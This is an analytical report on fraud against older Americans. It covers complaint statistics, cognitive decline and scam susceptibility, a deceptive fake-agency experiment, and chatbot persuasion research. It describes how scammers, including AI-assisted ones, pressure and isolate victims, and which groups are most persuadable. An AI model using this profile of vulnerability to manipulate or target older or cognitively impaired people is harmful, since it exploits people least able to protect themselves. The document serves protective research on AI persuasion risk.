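| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

Over those four years, the number of older people reporting a loss rose by 59%, while the money they reported losing quadrupled. Some of the largest losses began with a call or message from someone posing as an official or bank employee. Six-figure losses to such impersonators rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024, according to the FTC. Money Talks News reports that the caller typically warns that the victim's savings are in danger and must be moved. The caller often also coaches the victim on what to tell the bank and forbids them to talk to their family.

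These victims are rare. About 80 million Americans are over 60, so 6,769 reports a year is fewer than one for every 10,000 of them. Even if the true number were thirty times higher, a random sample of 1,000 older people would include only two or three victims.

### Fewer losses, but larger ones

Using 2024 complaints and adjusting for population, the FTC found that people over 60 were less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud. They were much more likely to report a fraud they had spotted before losing money, and 74% of their reports mentioned no loss.

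The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses once a fraud reaches them, or more inclined to report a fraud when they haven't lost money, or both. Complaints alone can't show which explanation is right. The remaining 26% also isn't a measure of susceptibility, because many people who hang up on a caller posing as their bank never report it to the government.

When older people do lose money, they tend to lose more than younger adults. In 2024 the median reported loss was $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for people over 80. The median for people over 80 rose to $2,000 in 2025. Per capita, people over 60 were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss.

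The complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) itself collects show a similar pattern. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the following totals by age. The averages are calculated from these totals and include complaints with no loss.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
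| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,000 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints, but Americans in their forties filed more per person, because there are about half as many of them.

The FBI's total for people over 60 is more than double the FTC's. *New FBI Report*, by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, explains that the FBI collects reports of internet crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. Adding the two totals would be wrong, since a victim can complain to both agencies.

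### Wealth

In the FBI's figures, the average loss to fraud more than triples between people's twenties and their forties, long before most people have any trouble with memory or judgement. People have more savings by their forties, which probably explains much of the increase, since a fraudster can't easily take more money than the victim has.

Older people's wealth could more than explain their share of fraud losses. According to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, baby boomers, aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, and the generation above them holds another 11%, for a total of 62%. People over 60 account for only about 46% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 for which the victim's age is known. Relative to what they own, older people seem to lose less than younger people.

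This comparison is crude. Much of older people's wealth is in houses and pensions, which are harder to send to a stranger than cash, and the richest households may not be the ones that fraudsters deceive. A better test would compare each loss with the victim's savings, but the published complaint figures don't include savings. For now, a large loss is weak evidence that the victim was easy to persuade. It may still be strong evidence of harm, since someone who loses their savings at 82 has little chance of earning them back.

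### Different scams have different victims

The age pattern varies so much between scams that describing a single "typical victim" would be misleading. The next table, calculated from the FBI's counts, excludes complaints with no stated age. People over 60 make up about a quarter of the US population.

| Type of fraud | Share of complaints from people over 60 | Their share of losses |
|---|---|---|
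| Extortion | 11% | 48% |
| Employment | 13% | 25% |
| Goods not paid for or delivered | 20% | 31% |
| Investment | 28% | 49% |
| Government impersonation | 29% | 60% |
| Romance | 47% | 68% |
| Technical support | 53% | 59% |
| Lotteries and inheritances | 54% | 77% |

In every row, older people's share of the money lost is larger than their share of the complaints. This is true even of sextortion, where criminals threaten to publish sexual images. People in their twenties filed 22,061 sextortion complaints and people over 60 filed 6,121, but the older group lost twice as much money.

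Complaints to the FTC show a similar ordering. In 2024, people over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a technical support scam, in which the caller pretends to fix the victim's computer. They were nearly three times as likely to report losing money to a prize or lottery scam, and 39% more likely to report losing money to a romance scam. Younger adults were more likely to report losses to shopping, investment and job scams (Fletcher, 2025, *FTC Data Insights*).

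Some of these differences reflect how often people encounter each type of fraud. Retired people rarely look for work, so they rarely meet fake recruiters. Fraudsters also choose whom to approach, and they may call more older people about computer viruses because they expect to succeed. A high rate of losses to technical support fraud among older people could come from more calls, more trust in the caller or less knowledge of computers. We can't tell from complaints how many people received the same call and ignored it.

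The way fraudsters make contact also varies with age. Among people over 60, frauds that began on social media accounted for the most loss reports and the most money lost in 2024. But people over 80 reported far more losses, and far larger total losses, from frauds that began with a telephone call than from those that began on social media. For people over 60, the median loss was $2,210 for telephone frauds and $650 for social media frauds. Nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far used typed conversations rather than telephone calls, and they did not test people over 80.

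Investment fraud is the type of fraud that least fits the stereotype of the gullible pensioner. Older people were much less likely than younger people to report an investment loss to the FTC in 2024, but they still lost more money to investment fraud than to any other type. Their losses to it passed $1 billion in 2025, compared with $448 million for government impersonation and $422 million for business impersonation, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

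Surveys of known investment fraud victims have found that many are confident and well informed. A 2006 study for the NASD Investor Education Foundation found that victims scored higher than non-victims on financial literacy questions. AARP's 2011 survey of fraud victims found that investment victims were more often male, married and well educated than the general public. Financial knowledge may not protect people much, or it may make them overconfident. The pattern could also arise because people who know about investments are more likely to have money to invest and to listen to an offer, so these surveys can't show that financial knowledge makes anyone easier to deceive.

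### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. People over 60 filed 3,143 of these complaints (14%) and lost $352 million (39%), an average of about $112,000 per complaint. They filed a somewhat larger share of complaints of every kind, 20%, and accounted for 37% of those losses.

Victims lost most of the money, $632 million, to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to run thousands of differently worded conversations or to imitate celebrities on video. They reported losing only a little over $5 million to the much better-known scams in which criminals use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

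These figures are a poor guide to how much fraud involves AI. A complaint counts only if the victim noticed or suspected AI, and good AI-written messages look like any others. The FBI says that many investment victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Other victims may wrongly blame AI for an ordinary script. The report's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints, well short of the total it gives. Novak notes that the FTC's October 2026 report has no data on AI.

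Even perfect counts of AI-enabled fraud wouldn't measure how much AI adds to fraud losses, because someone who lost $50,000 to a chatbot posing as a financial adviser might have lost the same amount to a human scammer over the phone.

### Paying more than once

A large loss often consists of many payments. In the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI describes, the victim first sends money to a fake trading site, where she sees invented profits. The criminals encourage her to invest more and may offer her a loan. When she tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees. Someone else may later offer to recover her losses, again for a fee.

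An experiment with a single short conversation measures, at most, something like how likely a person is to make the first payment. Later payments depend on other things, such as whether the victim can admit that the earlier money is gone and whether anyone in her life notices. Two groups might be equally likely to make the first payment, but one might be much more likely to keep paying.

The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People over 60 filed 2,529 of them, more than any other age group, and lost $541 million. The FBI warns that both loss figures may include money lost in the original scam. Among complaints with a known age, people over 60 filed 29% of those about recovery scams, only slightly more than their 25% share of complaints of all types.

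Repeat victims matter for sampling because they help distinguish a small risk that everyone shares from a large risk to a few, which can produce the same average. Suppose fraudsters deceive 5% of 1,000 people each year. If everyone runs the same independent 5% risk, two or three people will be deceived two years in a row. If 100 people each run a 50% risk and the other 900 run none, the annual rate is still 5%, but about 25 people will be deceived two years in a row. A study that missed those 100 people would find no risk.

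A high rate of repeat victims could mean that some people were more susceptible to begin with, but it could also mean that fraudsters return to people who have paid before. Either explanation would make the risk of fraud uneven.

### What complaints leave out

Age is optional on an FTC complaint, and only 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included it. If older people skip the question more often than younger ones, the published figures understate their share. There is some evidence that the reporting system affects the age mix. The FTC cites work by the economists Grosz and Raval, who found that after the agency made its reporting website easier to use, more people reported fraud, fewer left out their age, and the number of reports with a stated age rose most among older adults. Either the old website had discouraged older people from reporting or they had been more likely to leave out their age.

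Some victims don't report the fraud themselves. In 2024, about 16% of the reports about people over 80 came from someone else, such as an adult child, compared with about 2% for people in their thirties. The median loss in these second-hand reports was $6,000 for people over 80. Novak quotes a report from the child of a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to a man posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers had told her to keep the payments secret from her family. If nobody else had noticed, the loss might never have been counted.

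The number of complaints to the FBI from people over 60 rose by 37% in 2025, but nearly half of that increase came from phishing, meaning messages that try to steal passwords or other details. Phishing complaints from this age group more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064, while phishing complaints from all ages fell slightly. Criminals may have turned to older targets, but a change in how people report or record their age could produce the same numbers.

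Most fraud is never reported to either agency. In the FTC's surveys, 4.8% of victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. In another study, Raval compared customer records from nine fraud cases with the complaints database. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. None of the cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

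The FTC uses these rates to estimate the true cost of fraud. For 2024, it divided the $154 million in reported losses under $1,000 by 0.02 and the remaining $12.6 billion by 0.067. The result was about $196 billion for all ages, of which it assigned $81.5 billion to people over 60. When it instead assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained, the older group's total dropped to $10.1 billion. The same method gives a range of $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion for 2025.

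The range is so wide because nobody knows how many victims of very large frauds report them. Losing everything gives a person strong reasons both to seek help and to feel ashamed. The statistics are therefore least reliable for the victims whose losses make up most of the total.

Under-reporting could also affect the comparison between old and young. If one in 20 younger victims complains but only one in 40 older victims does, the true ratio of older to younger victims is twice the ratio in the complaints.

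### What surveys find

Victim surveys avoid this problem by asking a random sample of people about fraud, whether or not they complained. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, run by the UK's Office for National Statistics, asks people in private households about crimes they experienced in the previous year. In this survey, people over 75 are generally less likely to be victims of fraud than middle-aged people, so differences in who complains don't fully explain the pattern in American complaints.

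But the survey counts a good deal of fraud that involved no persuasion, such as a criminal using stolen card details. It also leaves out care homes, and it depends on people recognising and remembering the fraud, so it misses victims of romance scams who still believe the relationship is real.

Surveys also mostly capture small losses. In the FTC's 2017 survey, half of the victims who gave an amount had lost $100 or less, and three-quarters had lost $250 or less. A survey of a few thousand people can estimate how many people lose money, but it will include very few of those with six-figure losses, which make up most of the total.

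Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the research on age and concluded that there is "no compelling evidence" that older adults are disproportionately victims of consumer fraud. They suggested that experience and changes in lifestyle might offset any decline in mental ability. Their argument was about how many older people become victims, so the recent growth in six-figure losses doesn't refute it, but that growth does make the number of victims a less useful summary of the harm.

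Burnes, Henderson and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 12 studies in *Prevalence of Financial Fraud and Scams Among Older Adults in the United States*. Their widely quoted estimate is that fraud affects 5.4% of older adults each year, or about one in 18, with a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. This can't show whether older people are victims more often than younger people, because the study didn't estimate a rate for younger people.

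The estimate fits reasonably well with the complaints. One in 18 of 80 million people would be about 4.4 million victims a year. In 2025, about 123,000 people who gave their age as 60 or over reported a loss to the FTC. That is about 3% of the estimated victims, or 6% if people who left out their age were just as likely to be 60 or over, which is close to the reporting rates Raval found.

Burnes and his co-authors limit their estimate of one in 18 to older adults who live in the community and are cognitively intact. The rate could be considerably higher among older people whose memory and judgement have begun to decline.

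## How does cognitive decline change susceptibility to deception?

Most surveys of fraud leave out people whose memory is failing, so they can't show how much memory loss adds to the risk. Much of the best evidence comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which has followed older people in the Chicago area since 1997. Its researchers test participants' memory and thinking every year. They have asked about scams since 2010, and in 2021 they ran a fake scam to see who would fall for it.

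### Normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Memory, speed of thought and the ability to switch between ideas tend to weaken with normal aging, as Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues note in *Practical judgment in aging* (2026). People with mild cognitive impairment have declined further but still manage daily life. To classify someone as having mild cognitive impairment, Sergeyev and colleagues required scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the person's age and education on two or more memory tests, along with signs of decline in everyday life.

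Dementia is a loss of memory, language or judgement severe enough to interfere with everyday activities. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. Mild cognitive impairment often comes before dementia. About a third of people with this impairment go on to develop Alzheimer's dementia, while 31% return to normal, according to research that Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues cite in *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (2026).

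Mild cognitive impairment and dementia are both common among older people. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) estimates that about 20% of Americans over 65, or roughly 12 million people, have mild cognitive impairment. Another 7.4 million have Alzheimer's dementia, including 13% of women over 65 and 10% of men. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* (2026) reports on tests of 1,037 people over 65 in Northern Ireland, of whom 15.8% were classified as having mild cognitive impairment and 6.2% as having dementia.

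Estimated rates of dementia and mild cognitive impairment vary widely between countries and methods. *Harmonized prevalence estimates of dementia in Europe vary strongly with childhood education* (2025) gives dementia rates of 4.6% for Switzerland and 22.7% for Spain. For Hungary, the estimated rate of mild cognitive impairment is 23.5% under one classification method and 9.6% under another.

The risk of developing Alzheimer's dementia rises steeply with age, even among people over 65. The Alzheimer's Association cites 2011 estimates that 0.4% of Americans aged 65 to 74 develop it each year, compared with 7.6% of those aged 85 and over. A study of hundreds of people over 65 could therefore include very few with dementia if most were in their late sixties.

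### Changes before a diagnosis

*Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) studied 420 members of the Rush project who did not have dementia. Their average age was 83.5, and 86 of them had mild cognitive impairment. The researchers used each person's past test results, which covered five and a half years on average, to estimate how fast their memory and thinking had declined. They compared this rate with the person's answers to five statements about scams. For example, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they always had to answer the phone, even without knowing who was calling.

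People whose cognition had declined faster gave answers that suggested greater susceptibility, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and starting level of cognition. A decline one standard deviation faster was associated with a score roughly 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale, about the same difference as being five years older. This is small compared with the standard deviation between people, which was 0.7. The link remained among the 334 people with no diagnosable impairment, though the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.037).

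Faster decline also predicted worse decisions about money and health care. Participants answered 12 questions about tables of mutual funds and health insurance plans, such as which fund charged the lowest fee. A decline one standard deviation faster had about the same effect on their scores as seven extra years of age.

Financial mistakes are common among people with Alzheimer's disease. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* (2025) describes research that found patients overspent and were susceptible to telephone and email scams. The Rush results suggest that some of these problems start before diagnosis, though picking the right fund from a table is only a rough guide to how someone manages real money.

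Later studies of the same cohort tested the reverse, whether answers about scams could predict dementia. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes a study of 935 people who did not have dementia at the start. Over about six years, 152 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 others had mild cognitive impairment. People with low scam awareness at the start had twice the risk of those with high awareness. During the study, 264 participants died, and autopsies showed more Alzheimer's-related brain changes in those who had been less aware of scams.

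The most recent analysis, by Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, covers 1,092 people, of whom 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia during an average of five years. The researchers modelled the age of onset, *T*, as

log *T* = β₀ + β₁ × (scam score) + error,

and estimated β₁ at −0.039. Each extra point on the scale therefore multiplies the expected age of onset by e^(−0.039), or about 0.96. People near the top of the range scored 3.6 and people near the bottom 1.6. This two-point difference brings the expected age forward from 98.2 to 90.9.

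The seven-year gap is a projection, because most participants did not develop dementia during the study. The average age of those who did was 89.5. The model estimates when the others would develop it, although many of them will die of other causes well before 98. The association itself is more secure, since it held after the researchers adjusted for test scores at the start of the study, and also among the 770 people whose memory and thinking were normal.

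Boyle and colleagues suggest that early disease in the brain weakens judgement before memory tests can detect the disease. If so, memory tests would miss some people whose susceptibility has begun to rise. But three of the five statements used to score susceptibility are about answering the phone, staying on the line with a stranger and listening to a telemarketer. These mostly measure exposure, so a high score may mean that someone talks to more fraudsters without being any easier to convince.

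### A fake government agency

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues tested what people would actually do. With help from an American investor-education foundation, they invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. Posing as this agency, they told each participant that they had noticed unusual activity on a file essential to the participant's Social Security pension and Medicare health insurance.

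In October and November 2021, the researchers sent two letters to each of 644 people, asking them to ring a free number or visit a website to confirm their details. They emailed the same story to the 223 people whose addresses they had. A live agent also tried to telephone everyone twice, to ask whether a change to their account was genuine and to request personal information. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers did not seek separate consent for it.

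The participants had an average age of 85.6, and the oldest was nearly 105. Of the 644, 186 answered a call and 17 rang the free number. The researchers sorted everybody into three groups:

- 441 people (68.5%) neither answered nor rang.
- 97 people (15.1%) engaged but were sceptical. They asked what the agency was, for example, or refused to cooperate, and they gave nothing away.
- 106 people (16.4%) engaged without scepticism or gave the agent what he or she wanted.

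Nearly three-quarters of the last group, or 12% of everyone contacted, gave personal information. Close to 5% of everyone contacted gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The people who called the number seem to have been the easiest to fool, since 12 of the 17 fell for the story, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered the phone.

However, "fell for the story" is a broad category. It includes people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which is a natural reply to a security warning. Nobody asked them for money. The 16.4% therefore can't be compared directly with Burnes and his co-authors' estimate that one in 18 older adults is a victim of fraud each year.

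Yu and colleagues think their result is probably too low for older people in general. Real fraudsters impersonate agencies that exist and put people under much more pressure. The participants were also well educated, averaging 16 years of schooling. But they had spent years in a research project and may have been unusually willing to answer a stranger's questions. The researchers based the groups on telephone contact alone, so some people in the "did not engage" group may have responded online. The website received 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only 20 of the visitors.

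The study reached much older and more impaired people than any online panel would, but its sample was 92% white and 78% female, and only 36 participants were Black. It therefore provides little evidence about Black Americans, who have one of the highest rates of dementia. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that 19% of Black Americans over 65 have Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 10% of white Americans.

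The groups did not differ detectably in age, loneliness, depression or general trust in others, which are common explanations for why people fall for scams. The sceptics knew more about finance, answering 80% of the financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 73% among those who fell for the story.

### Risk per contact and risk per conversation

Of the 644 participants, 82 had dementia. Yu and colleagues report how many people with dementia were in each group, but not how often those who engaged fell for the story. The next table gives that rate, calculated from the published counts.

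| | With dementia (82 people) | Without dementia (562 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not engage | 63 (77%) | 378 (67%) |
| Engaged, sceptical | 4 (5%) | 93 (17%) |
| Fell for the story | 15 (18%) | 91 (16%) |
| **Fell for it, among those who engaged** | **15 of 19 (79%)** | **91 of 184 (49%)** |

Per person contacted, dementia made almost no difference. Per conversation, people with dementia did much worse. Both results are possible because people with dementia were less likely to engage at all:

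with dementia: 23% engaged × 79% of those fell for it = 18%

without dementia: 33% engaged × 49% of those fell for it = 16%

Every participant in a chatbot study has the conversation, so the study measures something much closer to the 79% and 49% than to the 18% and 16%. Such a study might find people with dementia far more susceptible than others. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that a fraudster would deceive more people by calling a thousand people with dementia than by calling a thousand others.

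Only 19 people with dementia engaged, so the 79% (15 people) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 92%. The gap between 79% and 49% is statistically significant (p = 0.016 by Fisher's exact test), but it would not be if two of those 15 had voiced some suspicion. The rate per contact is also uncertain, and for people with dementia it could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 11 points higher than for the others.

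These rates are also hard to apply to a laboratory study because the people who engaged had chosen to. The 19 people with dementia who answered or called were probably less impaired than many of the 63 who didn't. Yu and colleagues suggest that someone with severe impairment may be unable to respond to any approach, honest or not. Among people without dementia, those who didn't answer the phone may have been the most suspicious.

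Suppose all 644 people had talked to the agent. Among people with dementia, the share who fell for the story would have been 18% if none of the 63 unreached people had fallen for it, and 95% if all of them had. For people without dementia, the range is 16% to 83%. The experiment can't show where in these ranges the true rates lie.

Two other studies make it more plausible that poorer cognition raises susceptibility once an attempt has reached someone. In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (2020), Beach, Czaja and colleagues had about 500 people over 60 read six scams, including an investment offer and a sweepstake, and asked how credible each one seemed. Everyone read all six, so differences in exposure couldn't affect the result. People with poorer memory, reasoning or speed of thought found the scams more credible.

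The other study, *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 adults aged 18 to 90 on phishing emails in a laboratory and in daily life. Susceptibility rose with age, most steeply among people who had both poorer working memory and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People who were worse at telling phishing from safe emails in the laboratory were also more susceptible in daily life.

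Even so, 91 of the 106 people who fell for the fake agency (86%) did not have dementia. Some of those 91 presumably had mild cognitive impairment, as about a fifth of the participants in the 2012 study did. The published table doesn't count them separately, so the experiment can't show whether mild impairment alone makes people more susceptible.

### Is mild decline riskier than severe decline?

Mild cognitive decline might put people at greater risk of deception than severe decline. Sergeyev and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which risk rises and then falls as cognition declines. People with normal cognition can rely on their judgement. People with mild decline have weaker judgement but still handle their own money and calls, which people with advanced dementia rarely do.

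*Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to showing such a pattern. The researchers interviewed 50 older people in Japan with cognitive decline, some of whom had mild dementia, and 51 without cognitive decline. Participants rated themselves on statements such as whether a stranger's strong tone would frighten them. Among those with cognitive decline, less impaired people scored as more vulnerable. Scoring ten points worse on a 70-point impairment test was associated with a vulnerability score about 1.6 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 18.

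Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with more severe decline may have trouble understanding the scam at all, whereas Sergeyev and colleagues' explanation is that they rarely answer the phone. The difference matters for laboratory studies, because putting people in front of a chatbot would remove any protection that comes from rarely answering the phone, but not protection that comes from being unable to follow the fraudster's story.

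The Japanese result is weak evidence for either explanation, though. The group with mild decline as a whole scored 4.9 and the other group 4.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the paper's title calls mild decline a risk factor. The researchers began with nine statements, found that the answers were barely consistent with each other, and dropped three. They then used a statistical procedure to choose among 20 possible predictors with only 50 people in the group, which often produces patterns that don't recur.

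A simpler explanation is that people with more severe decline may have scored as less vulnerable because they no longer noticed, or couldn't remember, how they behaved with strangers. In the Rush experiment, where an agent recorded what people did, 15 of the 19 people with dementia who engaged fell for the story. Confusion did not seem to protect them, although the researchers don't report how severe their dementia was.

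Sergeyev and colleagues' own study included 30 people with normal cognition, 30 with mild cognitive impairment and 33 with *subjective cognitive decline*, meaning that they or someone close to them had noticed a decline but their test results were normal. Nobody in the study had dementia, so it couldn't show whether risk falls again in severe decline. The results depended a lot on whom the researchers asked. The three groups scored about the same when participants described their own susceptibility to scams, but not when relatives and friends rated how vulnerable the participants were to exploitation. Those ratings averaged 3.3 for people with normal cognition, 7.1 for those with subjective decline and 6.5 for those with mild impairment. Only the difference between normal cognition and subjective decline was statistically significant.

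The relatives and friends also reported that one participant had tried to open a bank account for a romance scammer and had bought bitcoin from someone who had taken over a relative's Facebook account.

### Not noticing one's own decline

Questionnaires about scams can somewhat distinguish people who fall for a scam from people who don't. In the Rush experiment, people who fell for the fake agency averaged 2.55 on the project's scam scale, compared with 2.17 for people who didn't engage (higher scores mean less awareness), but the scores overlapped heavily. If they followed a normal curve, a random person who fell for the story would score higher than a random person who didn't engage only about 63% of the time.

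Self-reports can predict later fraud. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, followed 304 people in a national American survey who had answered six questions about their financial worries and vulnerability in 2018. By 2022, 12.5% of those with the highest scores reported having since been defrauded, compared with 1.9% of those with the lowest. Age made no detectable difference. However, only 19 people reported fraud, and the survey would have missed any victims who hadn't noticed it. The average participant was also 62, so few are likely to have had much cognitive decline.

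Cognitive decline makes self-reports harder to trust because it can damage people's ability to notice their own decline, a condition called *anosognosia*. According to one theory that Tsouvala and colleagues describe, people normally compare their performance with a stored picture of their abilities and update the picture when it no longer fits. If the updating fails, they keep believing they have abilities they have lost. The team's review of 42 studies found that awareness tends to change with the stage of disease. Some people in the earliest stage worry about problems that tests can't detect, while many with later disease overestimate how well they are doing.

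How common unawareness of deficits appears to be in mild cognitive impairment depends heavily on the question patients are asked. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment* (Moore, Lund and Russell, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, each of which measured awareness differently. In one study, only 4.6% of patients said no when asked whether their memory had become worse. In another, 58.2% said no when asked whether they had more memory problems than most people. The second question is a poor test of awareness, since an 80-year-old whose friends are equally forgetful could truthfully say no.

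Moore and colleagues also note that reports from relatives and others who know the patient often match test results, while patients' own reports do not. Six of the 11 studies found a significant link between patients' reduced awareness of their problems and later dementia. In one of them, 83% of people who reported no problems developed dementia, compared with 44% of those who reported problems.

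*Subjective Age Moderates the Relationship Between Global Cognition and Susceptibility to Scams* (Weissberger, Lim and colleagues, 2023) found that lower cognition went with greater self-reported susceptibility, except among people who felt unusually young for their age. Feeling young might protect people, or it might make them less likely to admit a weakness. The study had only 65 participants and can't distinguish between these explanations.

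Asking participants about their health is a poor way to find people with cognitive decline, whether to include or exclude them, because many have no diagnosis to report. According to *Cohort Profile Update* (2026), almost two-thirds of dementia cases worldwide are undiagnosed, with estimates from 31% to 96% depending on the region and setting. If a study recruited 1,000 people over 65 and dementia were as common among them as in Northern Ireland, 62 would have it. At the worldwide rate of undiagnosed cases, a question about diagnosis would identify about 21 of them and miss 41.

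The manipulation study by Sabour and colleagues accepted only people who said they were healthy. This criterion would exclude someone who knew her memory was failing but admit someone with the same impairment who hadn't noticed it, provided he could manage the computer. People who know about their decline may also be more likely to take precautions, such as asking a relative to check an unusual request. If so, the participants with cognitive decline who passed the screening would tend to be the less careful ones.

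## Does AI persuasion work better on some people than on others?

Persuasion experiments mostly don't find large differences between groups, even though cognitive decline may make some people much easier to deceive. Political scientists have run such experiments for decades, usually with written messages rather than chatbots, and they tend to find that the same message moves young and old people by similar amounts. They call real differences between people or groups in how much the same treatment changes them *effect heterogeneity*. When there is little of it, the choice of participants hardly matters, because testing any group gives about the same result.

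### Persuasion in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) gives the fullest statement of this view. Based on many randomised experiments with Americans, the book argues that people who encounter a new fact or argument shift their views slightly towards it, whatever their age, education, race or party. A typical effect is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and between a third and a half of it remains after ten days.

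In one of his examples, Coppock and two co-authors had people read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Others read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The results cover 860 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. The article raised support by this many points:

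| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Republicans and Democrats started far apart, by more than a point among the crowdworkers and about 2.5 points among the professionals, but the article moved all four groups the same way.

The largest of Coppock's four effects is about four times the smallest, and the crowdworkers moved roughly twice as far as the professionals. Coppock treats the effects as similar, which they are for his main question of whether arguments backfire. But the difference matters in a risk estimate, where doubling the effect could double the number of victims.

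Coppock distinguishes a weak form of his hypothesis, that information doesn't push groups in opposite directions, from a strong form, that it moves everybody by the same amount. He writes that the strong form is easy to refute because a large enough experiment will find, say, a 3-point effect in one party and a 5-point effect in the other. He thinks such gaps rarely matter in politics.

### The same experiments on two kinds of sample

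The evidence most relevant to sampling comes from *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018). The paper used 27 survey experiments that researchers had run twice, once on a nationally representative American sample and once on Mechanical Turk. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people through random telephone numbers or addresses and gives internet access to those who lack it, so these samples included some people who never join a crowd-working platform.

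Earlier work had already shown that average effects in the two kinds of sample were close. This could happen because everyone responds alike, or because people respond very differently but those who join Mechanical Turk happen to be about as persuadable, on average, as everyone else. The second explanation would be much less reassuring, since the match might not hold for another topic.

To tell these apart, the researchers sorted participants into 16 overlapping groups by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology, and estimated the effect of each message on each group in both samples. They then compared the two sets of estimates using a slope, where 1 means perfect correspondence. The slope was 0.95 for people over 60 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.29) and 0.93 for people without a college degree.

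Of 393 comparisons between the two samples, 59 (15%) showed a statistically significant difference, about three times as many as chance alone would produce. But no message had significant effects in opposite directions on the same group in the two samples.

The groups within each experiment also barely differed. If over-60s really were more open to a particular message, it should have moved them more than other groups in both samples. But the groups that moved most in the national sample were mostly not those that moved most on Mechanical Turk, so the differences looked like noise around a shared average. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples gave similar results mainly because people respond alike.

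*Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, published in 2026, does not change this conclusion, but it shows that less data supports it. The original paper's total of 101,745 responses counted some survey waves several times, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. One of the national samples had 396 people rather than 1,206. Dividing them into three age bands, and then by whether they saw the message, leaves about 66 in each group.

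This is still the best evidence that crowdworkers can stand in for the public, and anyone who claims that sampling ruins persuasion research has to address it. It covers ordinary survey experiments, in which Americans read or watched something online and then gave an opinion.

### What the AI experiments found

If people differ in which arguments persuade them, a chatbot should do better when it knows whom it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments on British political issues. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, education and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. The researchers take this as support for theories that people differ little in which arguments persuade them.

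But it bears only on whether different arguments work best on different people, not on whether some people are easier to persuade overall. Suppose that any reasonable argument moves Ann by 2 points and Bill by 20, and that the same argument works best on both. Telling a chatbot which of them it is talking to would not make it more persuasive, even though Bill is ten times as persuadable. A risk estimate depends on how many people are like Bill, and personalisation could add nothing even in a population with many such people.

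These experiments had 42,357 different participants, so they could have measured differences by age more precisely than most others. However, the supplement's table of contents lists no breakdown by age. The researchers note that a few people gave their age as over 100, apparently by mistake. Typing errors like these could make up much of the oldest group in a sample with very few real 90-year-olds.

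People's initial opinions did make a large difference. Conversations with the chatbot moved participants by an average of 9.4 points, but moved those who had initially disagreed with it by an average of 15.2. This is partly because a person who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

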